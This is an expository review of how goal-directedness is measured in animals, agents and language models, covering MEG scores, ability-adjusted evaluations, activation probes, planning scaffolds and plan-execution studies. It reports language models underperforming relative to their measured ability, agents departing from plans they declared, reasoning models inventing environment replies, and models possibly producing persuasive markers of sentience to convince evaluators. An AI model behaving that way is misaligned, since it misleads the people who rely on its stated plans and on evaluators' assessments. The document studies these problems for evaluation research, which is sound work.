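The method of Richens and colleagues recovers what an agent knows, but only if the rater already knows the agent's goal. A rater who doesn't can propose a goal and check how well it predicts the agent's behaviour, which amounts to applying the intentional stance by calculation. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) and introduce it with the example of a mouse.

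The mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right with equal probability, and the mouse notices which side before it moves. The mouse seems to want the cheese if it always moves towards it, but not if it moves at random. The calculation gives a number to behaviour between these two extremes.

The rater first writes down a causal model with three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. The rater treats the move as a decision and proposes a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a value, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The rater then works out how a mouse with this utility function would behave and compares the prediction with the mouse's actual behaviour.

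Real mice make mistakes, and a prediction that the mouse never errs would fail at the first wrong turn. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a family of predictions, one for each average utility that a mouse could achieve. For each average, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, or in other words has the highest entropy. The prediction then assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does at the proposed goal. The score comes from the best prediction in the family:

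MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, U is the proposed utility function, and the maximum runs over the predictions π′ in the family for U. The sum runs over the mouse's decisions. For each decision D, Pa_D is what the mouse can observe when it decides, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm is higher when the move the mouse made had a higher probability under π′, and the second is the same quantity for a random guess. E_π averages the difference over the mouse's actual behaviour, so the score measures how much better the proposed goal predicts the mouse's moves than random guessing does.

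With a single two-way choice, each prediction is a probability *q* that the mouse takes the cheese side. Suppose the mouse takes that side 90% of the time. The best prediction is *q* = 0.9, and its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. A random guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). MacDermott and colleagues calculate 0.19 nats for a mouse that takes the cheese side 80% of the time.

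| What the mouse does | Score towards the cheese (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Moves at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Takes the cheese side 60% of the time | 0.02 |
| Takes the cheese side 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Takes the cheese side 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| Always takes the cheese side | 0.69 |
| Avoids the cheese side 90% of the time | 0.37 |

The mouse that always goes left scores 0 because, although its moves are perfectly predictable, supposing it wants cheese doesn't help predict them. The mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as the one that seeks it, because its moves depend on the cheese just as strongly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark such cases, but they leave it out for simplicity.

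A rater may suspect that an agent has a goal without knowing which one, and can then take the highest goal-directedness score over a set of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal while a wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an agent that always acted optimally. Its score towards the official goal fell as the goal grew, because many policies do well at an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence of trying. But when they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

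### Ability and willingness

A mouse that takes the cheese side only 60% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell. The score of 0.02 doesn't distinguish the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by comparing an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_πc] − E[R_π₀]).

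R is the return, a measure of success at the task. E[R_π] is the agent's average return, E[R_π₀] is the average return for random actions, and the maximum is the best average return that any policy with the agent's level of ability, *c*, can achieve. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose a separate smell test shows that the mouse can identify the cheese side 90% of the time. If it takes that side on only 60% of trials, it scores (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the smell test shows that it can identify the side only 60% of the time, the same behaviour scores 1, because the mouse is taking the cheese side as often as its sense of smell allows.

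Everitt and colleagues applied this to language models in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the first task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading was off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the block's height, so a good estimate took several readings. In the second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. The third task also required it to build those towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupted it. The fourth task added the noisy measurements to the third.

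To estimate a model's ability, the team tested it on the parts of each task separately. For the first task, they asked the model only to measure the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding recorded errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. The result is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully in the full task as when it only had to measure.

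Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. The team queried the models, which came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be uncertain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

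The score also differed from task performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they performed about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a requested arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement, so they scored lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below the level its abilities allowed.

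Models may get worse as a conversation grows longer, but this doesn't fully explain the results, although length did seem to matter for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects something about the model. But all the tasks used blocks, and the method assumes that a model tries harder at a small task than at a large one. If it is careless in both, the evaluators will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A model may also score low because its developers trained it to keep its answers short. If it stops measuring early, it may be pursuing brevity over building the tower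 well.

Persistence can also make a model look more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues counted how many measurements each model took in a task that consisted only of measuring, and found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action. The count alone could not distinguish this from deliberate effort, just as repeated lever presses alone don't show whether a rat is pursuing a goal or acting from habit.

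All eight models are now several generations old. The team also tried some of the reasoning models of the time, but their outputs often included made-up replies from the environment, which made systematic testing difficult. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems. Ability still has to be checked separately, which is why *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests its agent's capabilities first.

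### A maze with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard test the mouse example with cases meant to make it fail. In the simplest case, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese optimally. They conclude that, without a qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

The formula already handles the empty maze by giving every mouse there a score of 0. When no move affects the utility, the mouse can achieve only one average utility, and the most random policy that achieves it is to choose moves uniformly at random. Rajcic and Søgaard accept in a footnote that the score is 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours count as equally directed towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, not a fraction of the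 maximum, so it doesn't matter that 0 is also the maximum in a maze that provides no evidence. They also say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. For example, a hungry mouse might search an empty maze for cheese, and a rater would have to put it in a maze that sometimes contains cheese to find out what it wants.

The adjustment for ability, which Rajcic and Søgaard suggest could in theory help with such cases, doesn't help here. Without cheese, the best possible result equals the random result, so the formula for GD divides zero by zero.

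In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can be goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly say that whether this result applies here depends on how the rater sets up the model. If the model records only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, both moves have the same utility and the score is 0. If it also records the side from which the mouse arrived, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 towards arriving from one side.

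MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on variables as a limitation. If the rater includes an agent's own actions among the possible goals and allows any utility function over them, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They note that scoring a language model against the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. If the rater leaves out the variable that the agent cares about, the score will be misleadingly low.

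Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to specify a goal, which they also illustrate with the tennis player, is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, to claim it and eat it later, or perhaps just to own it legally.

The formula can separate some of these candidates if the rater varies the maze. Suppose a mouse takes the cheese side 90% of the time when the cheese is cheddar, but chooses at random when it is gouda. In a maze that contains only cheddar, "wants cheese" and "wants cheddar" both score 0.37. If half the trials use gouda, the mouse reaches the cheese on 70% of all trials, and "wants cheese" scores 0.08. "Wants cheddar" scores higher, at 0.18, because it predicts that the mouse will take the cheese side on 90% of cheddar trials and 50% of gouda trials.

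Like the comparison between planners and their imitators in the two-step task, this comparison works only for goals that someone has thought to include. Some goals will also have tied scores. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent must score at least as high for the earlier outcome. If the mouse can reach the cheese only through a gate, and nothing else it does matters, it will score at least as high for the gate as for the cheese. This is useful for safety work, because an agent with plans for next week will already show signs of goal-directedness towards tomorrow. But a high score for a goal doesn't show that the agent wants it for its own sake.

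The last objection concerns a case with two mice. Both can smell the cheese, and they choose at the same time. Because each mouse's decision depends on the other's, the arrows in the causal model form a loop, which the formula does not allow. If the mice compete and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle some of these situations, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

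The published definition doesn't cover this case, but a rater can partly work around the problem. A mouse can react only to what its rival has already done, so a model with enough time steps has no loops. The rater can then treat the rival's policy as part of the environment and score the first mouse as before. However, the score applies only to that rival, and a mouse that looks aimless against one rival might turn out to be bluffing against another.

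### Looking for the goal inside a network

All of these scores require someone to state the goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to avoid this by training a classifier on examples. Imagine that someone tosses a coin. On heads, they invent a random reward function and take a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. On tails, they pick a policy at random. Xu and Rivera define the goal-directedness of a policy as the odds that it came from heads:

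G(π) = P(heads | π) / (1 − P(heads | π)).

If the classifier gives heads a probability of 0.8, G is 4. A second version compares policies for sparse reward functions, which reward only a few situations, with policies for random reward functions in general. The idea is that sparse rewards require looking further ahead.

Xu and Rivera first tried this in small simulated environments with ten states and four actions. The best clue that a policy had come from a reward function was how rarely its actions left the agent in the same state. Policies with higher scores also tended to reach more states. Both clues come from the policy and the layout of the environment, so at this stage Xu and Rivera were still judging behaviour.

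Xu and Rivera then studied the internal activity of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. They trained some copies on maths problems with feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others with feedback on one random token per sequence, as stand-ins for dense and sparse rewards. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their activations, then tested it on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. It rated the copies with feedback on one token as the most sparsely trained, followed by those with feedback on ten tokens and then those with full feedback. They report that accuracy above 70% is possible for the dense kind, and describe the evidence as preliminary.

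The classifier clearly detects something about training, but it is much less clear that it detects goal-directedness. The labels record how much feedback each copy received, and nobody showed that the one-token copies pursued goals more than the others. The one-token copies may have just changed less during training. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the ground truth is hard to establish and that their looser experiments allow more confounding variables.

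Rajcic and Søgaard challenged this kind of approach with an experiment on the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks. Each network learned one of two tasks, which involved separating different pairs of point clouds. A straight line could separate either pair, which guaranteed that training would succeed. Even so, neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier could tell from the weights which task a network had learned.

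But the information must be in the weights, because the weights determine how a network responds to every input. If the two tasks call for different answers, anyone could run a network on examples from both and see which ones it sorts correctly. The experiment therefore shows that these classifiers could not extract the information from a list of raw numbers. This is hard to do, partly because reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the list without changing what the network does, and a layer of just ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limits of their classifiers might explain the failure, but they prefer the explanation that networks do not encode goals directly.

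The experiment also doesn't test the method it was meant to undermine. Xu and Rivera's classifier read activations, not weights, and their copies all started from the same model, so a given unit probably played a similar role in each. Probing a single acting agent, as with Leela, is even easier. Sorting points into two groups is also hardly a goal in the relevant sense, since the small networks took no actions and had no outcomes to bring about. A more relevant negative result would come from an agent that reliably pursues a goal while well-controlled probes of its activations fail to detect it.

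The experiment does count against using one system's probe on another, and Rajcic and Søgaard's argument from multiple realisability is sound on this point. Even a single agent may have several mechanisms for pursuing cheese, so a probe that finds nothing may have been designed to detect the wrong one. They cite research in which brain cells in mice tracked the animal's progress through a task, and conclude that mice don't need an explicit representation of a goal to reach it. A probe for the goal's location could fail on such an animal even if a probe for progress succeeded.

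Their other argument is that the environment partly determines an agent's goal. Imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese, but only by looking for something yellow. A perfect probe might find "yellow" inside it and nothing about cheese. If all the cheese in its world is yellow and nothing else is, its behaviour won't show whether it wants cheese or yellow things. A rater could offer it white cheese and yellow soap, but if it goes for the soap, we could say that it wanted yellow things all along, or that it wanted cheese and made a mistake. Choosing between these descriptions may require facts about how the mouse learned and what looking for yellow used to achieve, none of which are inside the mouse now.

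This limits what a probe can establish, but probes are still useful. A rater who found "yellow" would know to expect trouble with soap, which months of watching the mouse in its usual maze might never reveal. MacDermott and colleagues also think methods that look inside an agent may eventually be better at identifying what it is pursuing and at predicting what it will pursue in new conditions. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly proposes using interventions to test whether a system has a mechanism that stores information about a goal or only appears to have a goal.

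### Scores relative to a model

When Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective, they mean that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and not a property that the system has by itself. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already built this relativity into their definition. They ask whether an observer does better to describe a system as a device, which follows rules for reacting to its inputs, or as an agent, which acts to achieve some goal. Giving both descriptions equal probability at the start, they use Bayes' rule to calculate

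P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a set of possible agents, and M_d is the same for a set of possible devices.

The test system is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description fit its moves much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 900 times more probable under the agent description. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough, still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

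In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned round before reaching it, and went to another. If the set of agents includes only those that never change goals, the device description makes these moves about a trillion times more probable than the agent description does. If the set also includes agents that occasionally change goals, the agent description makes the same moves more probable than the device description does, by an even larger factor.

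In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. The observer must decide where the system ends and its environment begins, which causal variables to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They call these choices a reference frame. Without a rule about which goals are meaningful, for instance, a broken thermostat stuck at 20° would count as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock would count as having the goal of rolling downhill. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

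Changing only the boundary between the mouse and its environment can move the mouse's score from one end of the scale to the other. One example is a mouse whose nose points to the correct side 60% of the time, and which always goes where its nose points. In a model where the mouse observes the position of the cheese, the nose is part of the mouse, and the score is 0.02. In a model where the mouse observes the smell, the nose is part of the environment. The mouse then always makes the best choice given its information, and the score is 0.69.

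Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. In the case of the nose, it is arbitrary only in the sense that the mouse doesn't determine the boundary. Someone who wants to know whether the cheese is safe should use the first model, and someone who wants to know whether the mouse is trying to get it should use the second. Both numbers are correct, and anyone can reproduce them.

In other cases, evidence can favour one frame over another. In Orseau and colleagues' comparison, the evidence favoured the agents that could change goals because they made the triangle's path far more probable than either alternative did, even though they had to spread their predictions over many possible changes of goal. The mixed trials with gouda favour "wants cheddar" in the same way. Rajcic and Søgaard's point that several interpretations can be equally valid holds for cheese and yellow things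 in a world where the two always coincide, but most interpretations don't predict equally well. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, though they leave open which principles are defensible. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to people using the measures as tools if they make the assumptions plain.

The score's dependence on the chosen model is a bigger problem when people compare systems, because no general rule converts a score under one model into a score under another. MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function leaves the score unchanged, and their result about the gate gives an inequality between two goals, but neither result helps when the model's boundary changes. Even scores from the same formula can mislead when tasks differ in size. A mouse that takes the cheese side 70% of the time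 over ten separate choices scores a total of 0.82, which is more than the 0.69 of a mouse that faces one choice and gets it right every time.

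## Language agents with an explicit planning module

A rater scoring the mouse had to guess its goal from its moves, but some language agents store their goals and plans as ordinary sentences in a file that a rater can read. In an early example, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), 25 characters live in a simulated town called Smallville. One language model, the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, generates what every character says and does. The scaffold around it has named parts for memory, reflection and planning. Park and colleagues compare the characters to animated Disney figures, and say in a footnote that the characters' behaviour does not imply genuine agency. Two philosophers have since argued that agents with this design have beliefs and desires.

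### One agent's day

Eddy Lin is a 19-year-old music student who lives with his parents. Like every agent in the town, he starts as a paragraph of description, which the scaffold splits into phrases and stores as his first memories. The scaffold then adds a dated sentence for each thing he perceives, including his own actions. Park and colleagues call this list the memory stream.

The list soon becomes too long to fit into a prompt, so the scaffold scores every record and retrieves only the best ones:

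score = recency + importance + relevance.

The scaffold rescales each term to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the scaffold last retrieved the record, so a record that has gone unused for a day keeps 89% of its recency score. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the record is created, giving a 2 to cleaning a room and an 8 to asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation.

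The scaffold starts a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day. It asks the model which general questions the last 100 records could answer, retrieves records relevant to those questions, and asks the model to draw conclusions from them. One conclusion about a student called Klaus was that he is dedicated to his research. The scaffold adds the conclusions to the memory stream, and later reflections can build on them.

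To plan Eddy's Wednesday, the scaffold prompts the model with his description and a summary of his Tuesday to produce a rough outline of the day. In the outline, he gets up at 8:00, goes to class at 10:00, composes from 1:00 to 5:00, has dinner at 5:30 and is in bed by 11:00. The scaffold then has the model divide this into hours, and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, such as a snack at 4:00, a short walk at 4:05 and some tidying at 4:50. It stores all of these plans in the memory stream too. Park and colleagues added planning because a model that chose each action separately would have Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

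Plans can change during the day. At each time step, the scaffold prompts the model with the agent's latest observations, and the model's output determines whether the agent continues with its plan or reacts. For example, at 4:56 Eddy's father John, home early from work, sees Eddy out walking. The scaffold retrieves memories about his son from John's memory stream, and the model outputs that John should ask Eddy about the composition. The scaffold then regenerates John's plan from that moment and produces the conversation.

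Eddy was walking at 4:56, when, according to the plan, he should have been tidying. The two published examples may come from different runs, so this proves nothing about the system. But a rater who read only the plan would miss this kind of mismatch.

### What the ablation measured

Park and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing parts of the scaffold to see what got worse. They ran the town for two game days and then interviewed the agents. The questions covered plans, such as what the agent would be doing at 10 the next morning, as well as self-knowledge, memory, reactions and reflection. They used four versions of the scaffold to generate answers for the same agent. A human worker watched a replay of that agent's life, inspected its memory stream, and then wrote a fifth set of answers in character.

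The team recruited 100 evaluators to rank the five sets of answers from most to least believable. The team then converted these rankings to ratings using TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of multiplayer games. Sets that were ranked above others more often received higher ratings.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Full scaffold | 29.89 |
| No access to reflections | 26.88 |
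| No access to reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human worker in character | 22.95 |
| No access to reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 |

All pairwise differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. Removing reflections lowered the rating by 3.01 points, removing plans as well lowered it by another 1.24, and removing observations too lowered it by another 4.43. No version kept reflections and lost only plans, so we cannot tell from the study how much planning adds to the full scaffold.

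The ablation also applied only to the interview. Every agent had already lived through two days with the full scaffold, and the weaker versions then lost access to some of its records. Park and colleagues chose this design because rerunning the town for each version would have produced different histories that were hard to compare. They think it probably understates the differences between versions, but it also means that nobody observed an agent going through a day without a planner. An agent with access to its plans can answer the question about 10 o'clock by repeating an entry, so a worse answer without that access doesn't show that the agent can't organise a day.

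The human workers' rating is a good reason not to treat believability as a measure of planning. People can plan, but their answers were rated lower than those of a scaffold with no access to plans. The evaluators judged how convincing an answer was for a particular character, and a good scriptwriter could do well on that test for a character that has no planner. The study does show that what a module stores affects how observers judge the agent.

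The agents' behaviour in the town is better evidence about planning. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Twelve other agents heard about it, and five of them turned up at the right place and time, which required them to remember the invitation and act on it. Of the seven who stayed away, three mentioned other commitments. The other four expressed interest when interviewed, but had not planned to go. Another agent, Tom, recalled that he was supposed to discuss the local election with Isabella at the party, but was not sure there was a party.

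### Beliefs, desires and free will

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask in *AI Wellbeing* under what conditions an AI system would have wellbeing. Since wellbeing seems to depend on having a mental life, they first consider whether agents like those in Smallville have beliefs and desires. They treat sentences in an agent's memory stream as candidate beliefs, and sentences there that state what the agent wants as candidate desires. They then test these candidates against several theories of mind.

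On some theories, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends mostly on its behaviour. Dispositionalists hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Interpretationists, including Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of what it does. Isabella invited guests, gathered materials and decorated the café, which is hard to explain without mentioning the party.

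Representationalism sets a stronger requirement, that an agent have internal states that have meaning and cause behaviour. The argument that language agents meet it rests on their design. The program feeds English sentences, which have meaning, to the model that chooses the actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents think in English.

The behavioural evidence is weaker than they suggest. They write that Isabella, the party's organiser, met every resident of Smallville and invited them, but Park and colleagues counted only 12 who had heard about it, half of the other residents. Isabella also rarely rejected a suggestion, even one for a professional networking event. Over time she adopted the other agents' interests, perhaps because the model's training had made it overly cooperative. Assuming that she wants a party still helps to predict what she does, which is enough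 for minimal goal-directedness, but it is less clear that she has stable desires of her own.

The design premise also has a gap, because a sentence in the memory stream can affect an action only if the scaffold retrieves it. One agent, Rajiv, had heard that a neighbour was running for mayor, but when asked about the election he replied that he hadn't been following it closely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could fairly answer that people forget things too, but then having a belief takes more than having a stored sentence. Retrieval has to work often enough for the sentence to influence what the agent does, and we can find out whether it does only by watching the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism, which requires that everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires be largely true of the system. For example, people who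 want to go to a party and know when it is usually plan to go, but four of Isabella's guests did not.

Some theories of belief could rule out beliefs in an agent even if its retrieval worked perfectly. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that belief partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. If he is right, an agent without consciousness is at most a borderline believer. Other theories require the organisation that psychologists find in human minds, in which case a language model with some text files may not have beliefs at all.

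Martela argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that language models combined with memory, planning and execution units have free will in a functional sense. One of his cases is Voyager, an agent that runs on GPT-4 and plays the video game Minecraft. Its standing goal is to discover and accomplish as many different things as possible, and GPT-4 turns this goal into plans. When Voyager crafts a new item, the scaffold saves the instructions in a library of skills, and later plans can use each saved skill as a single step.

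Martela argues that free will requires intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions, an approach he takes from Dennett and the philosopher Christian List. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, an agent has genuine alternatives only if internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, give it more than one real option. It does not have to escape cause and effect. It has control if its own states or intentions cause what it does.

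The evidence for the premise about intentional agency is mainly behavioural. The Debrief quotes Martela as saying that we need to assume free will in the latest agents to understand and predict them. But treating a system as a deliberator can make it easy to predict even if it doesn't deliberate. In the two-step task, the reward-as-cue learner's choices fit the standard pattern for a planner, although it only followed four learned cues. The premises about alternatives and control concern what happens inside the system, so they need evidence from its design or from experiments on that design.

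Voyager's design provides some of this evidence, because the skill library lets earlier successes shape later plans. The evidence is weaker for Martela's other case, a killer drone called Spitenik. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes the drone as fictional but with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. Because no one can observe its behaviour, any conclusion about it has to come from the design Martela imagines.

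### Whether agents follow written plans

These arguments assume that the plan in the file affects what the agent does. That would be false if, for example, a programmer accidentally deleted the line of code that passes Eddy's plan to the model when it chooses his next action. The planner would still write a schedule every morning, but the schedule would no longer affect anything. Anyone who read the scaffold code carefully would find this error, but they couldn't tell from the code whether a model that receives the plan follows it.

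*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language agents carry out their declared plans. Three language models wrote plans for simulated household chores, tasks on websites and repairs to real software. An ordinary agent loop received each plan as text and chose one action at a time. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between.

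Agents usually failed this check on one set of household tasks, one set of web tasks and the software repairs. Oota and colleagues summarise the success rate as 22–45%, but their detailed results also include 12% for the model Gemma-4 on software repair. Success rates were generally higher on a second set of web tasks. Agents failed more often when plans were longer. On the household tasks, agents using Gemma-4 kept 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones.

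Some of this decline comes from the test itself, because one missed step fails the whole plan and a longer plan has more steps to miss. If an agent keeps each step with the same probability *q*, it keeps a plan of *n* steps with probability *qⁿ*. Another model, DeepSeek-V4, kept 37% of the plans with four or five steps. If we take 4.5 and 6.5 as typical lengths, the formula predicts 24% for plans with six or seven steps, close to the measured 21%. For Gemma-4 the same calculation predicts 36%, but the measured rate was 5%. Length alone could therefore explain DeepSeek-V4's decline over this range, whereas Gemma-4 seems to keep each step less reliably when the plan is longer.

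People also disagree about when an agent has kept to its plan. Two annotators independently judged 100 runs, and their agreement was *κ* = 0.35, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The checking program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general finding that agents often depart from their plans.

A scaffold can enforce a plan by having its code give the agent one step at a time. Oota and colleagues built several scaffolds that work this way. Reading the code is enough to establish that the plan controls the order of the work, but an agent may still run out of its allotted actions before finishing the plan. When the plans for household tasks had goals and sub-goals, agents completed every step on only 30–41% of tasks.

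Enforcing plans in code did help the agents succeed. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the household tasks when it received its plan only as text, and 84% when the code enforced a plan with sub-goals. A scaffold that tried several plans and kept the best attempt reached 92%, though the extra attempts gave it an advantage. The quality of the written plans does not explain these gains. A language model judge rated the plans in the ordinary loop 2.84 out of 3 on average and those in the 92% scaffold 2.53, so ranking the two by their written plans would have put them in the wrong order.

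### Following a plan and merely matching it

An agent can also match a plan without using it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, with four language models. Here the developers write the plan. It tells the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues scored each run with

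PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

PPC is the share of planned phases that occur, and POC is the share that first occur in the right order. PPF is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that appear in the plan, the run or both, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that reproduces the bug before looking through the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91. An agent that only finds the code and patches it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63.

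The model Devstral-small very reliably went through the planned phases in order. But when Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from its instructions, it still went through the same phases in most runs. When they told it to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it usually reproduced the bug first anyway. It had apparently learned a routine in training that happened to match the standard plan. An agent can look as if it is following its instructions when they only describe what it would have done anyway, just as a mouse that always goes left will look as if it wants cheese if the cheese is always on the left.

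The opposite mistake is also possible. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely of the four models, but its success rate fell the most without the plan. The plan seems to have helped the model without determining the order of its actions. The evidence is messy, though, because the model was sensitive to the wording of its instructions. When the plan left out only the reproduction phase, many runs ended because the model kept producing commands in the wrong format.

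Repeating the plan every five steps made all four models succeed more often, which suggests that the plan's influence on an agent weakens as a run gets longer. Only DeepSeek-V3 clearly followed the plan more closely as a result.

Departing from a plan can be good judgement. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction step on easier bugs, where the description already contained enough information to find the fault. Agents without a plan solved some bugs that agents with one did not, in several cases because the agents with a plan had written a faulty test and kept trying to pass it. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against training agents to maximise compliance. Planning well includes revising a plan when circumstances change, so a compliance score should not be used to measure planning ability. Neither team tested the strongest models of 2026, which may follow plans more reliably.

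### The gaming problem

Agents that write good plans and then do something else are an example of a wider difficulty, which the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the gaming problem. They described it in connection with sentience, the capacity to feel. Scientists who study animal minds have no decisive test for sentience, so they look for many behavioural and physiological markers (YFile, 2023). A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes descriptions of those markers and examples of what people find persuasive, so it can produce the markers without being able to feel.

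In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch says that when an animal behaves as if it were sentient, the best explanation is that it is sentient. With a language model, unlike a mouse, we have to worry that it knows what humans find convincing and has decided to persuade them.

A marker is much weaker evidence of a capacity when something else would often produce it too. Suppose animals with the capacity show the marker 90% of the time, and animals without it show the marker 1% of the time. A rater who is 50% confident that an animal has the capacity, and then sees the marker, should move to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or 99%. But suppose a language model without the capacity would produce the marker 80% of the time because its training text is full of examples. If the other figures stay the same, the rater should move only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

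The same reasoning applies to planning. Human writing contains many schedules, to-do lists and declarations of intent, so a tidy plan is weak evidence that a language model can organise its actions. The interest that four agents expressed in Isabella's party is weak evidence for the same reason.

But the argument counts against a marker only as far as a system without the capacity could produce it, and some behaviour is much harder to copy. Scientific American describes a study of language models based on earlier work in which researchers gave hermit crabs shocks of different strengths to see when they would abandon their shells. Like the crab work, the new study did not rely on subjects' reports about themselves. A model therefore can't produce the marker just by describing itself, but it could still produce it in other ways, since it answers in text and people have written a great deal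 about putting up with pain for a reward. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' statements with their choices, and found that the two agreed only for some models and more closely under some conditions than others.

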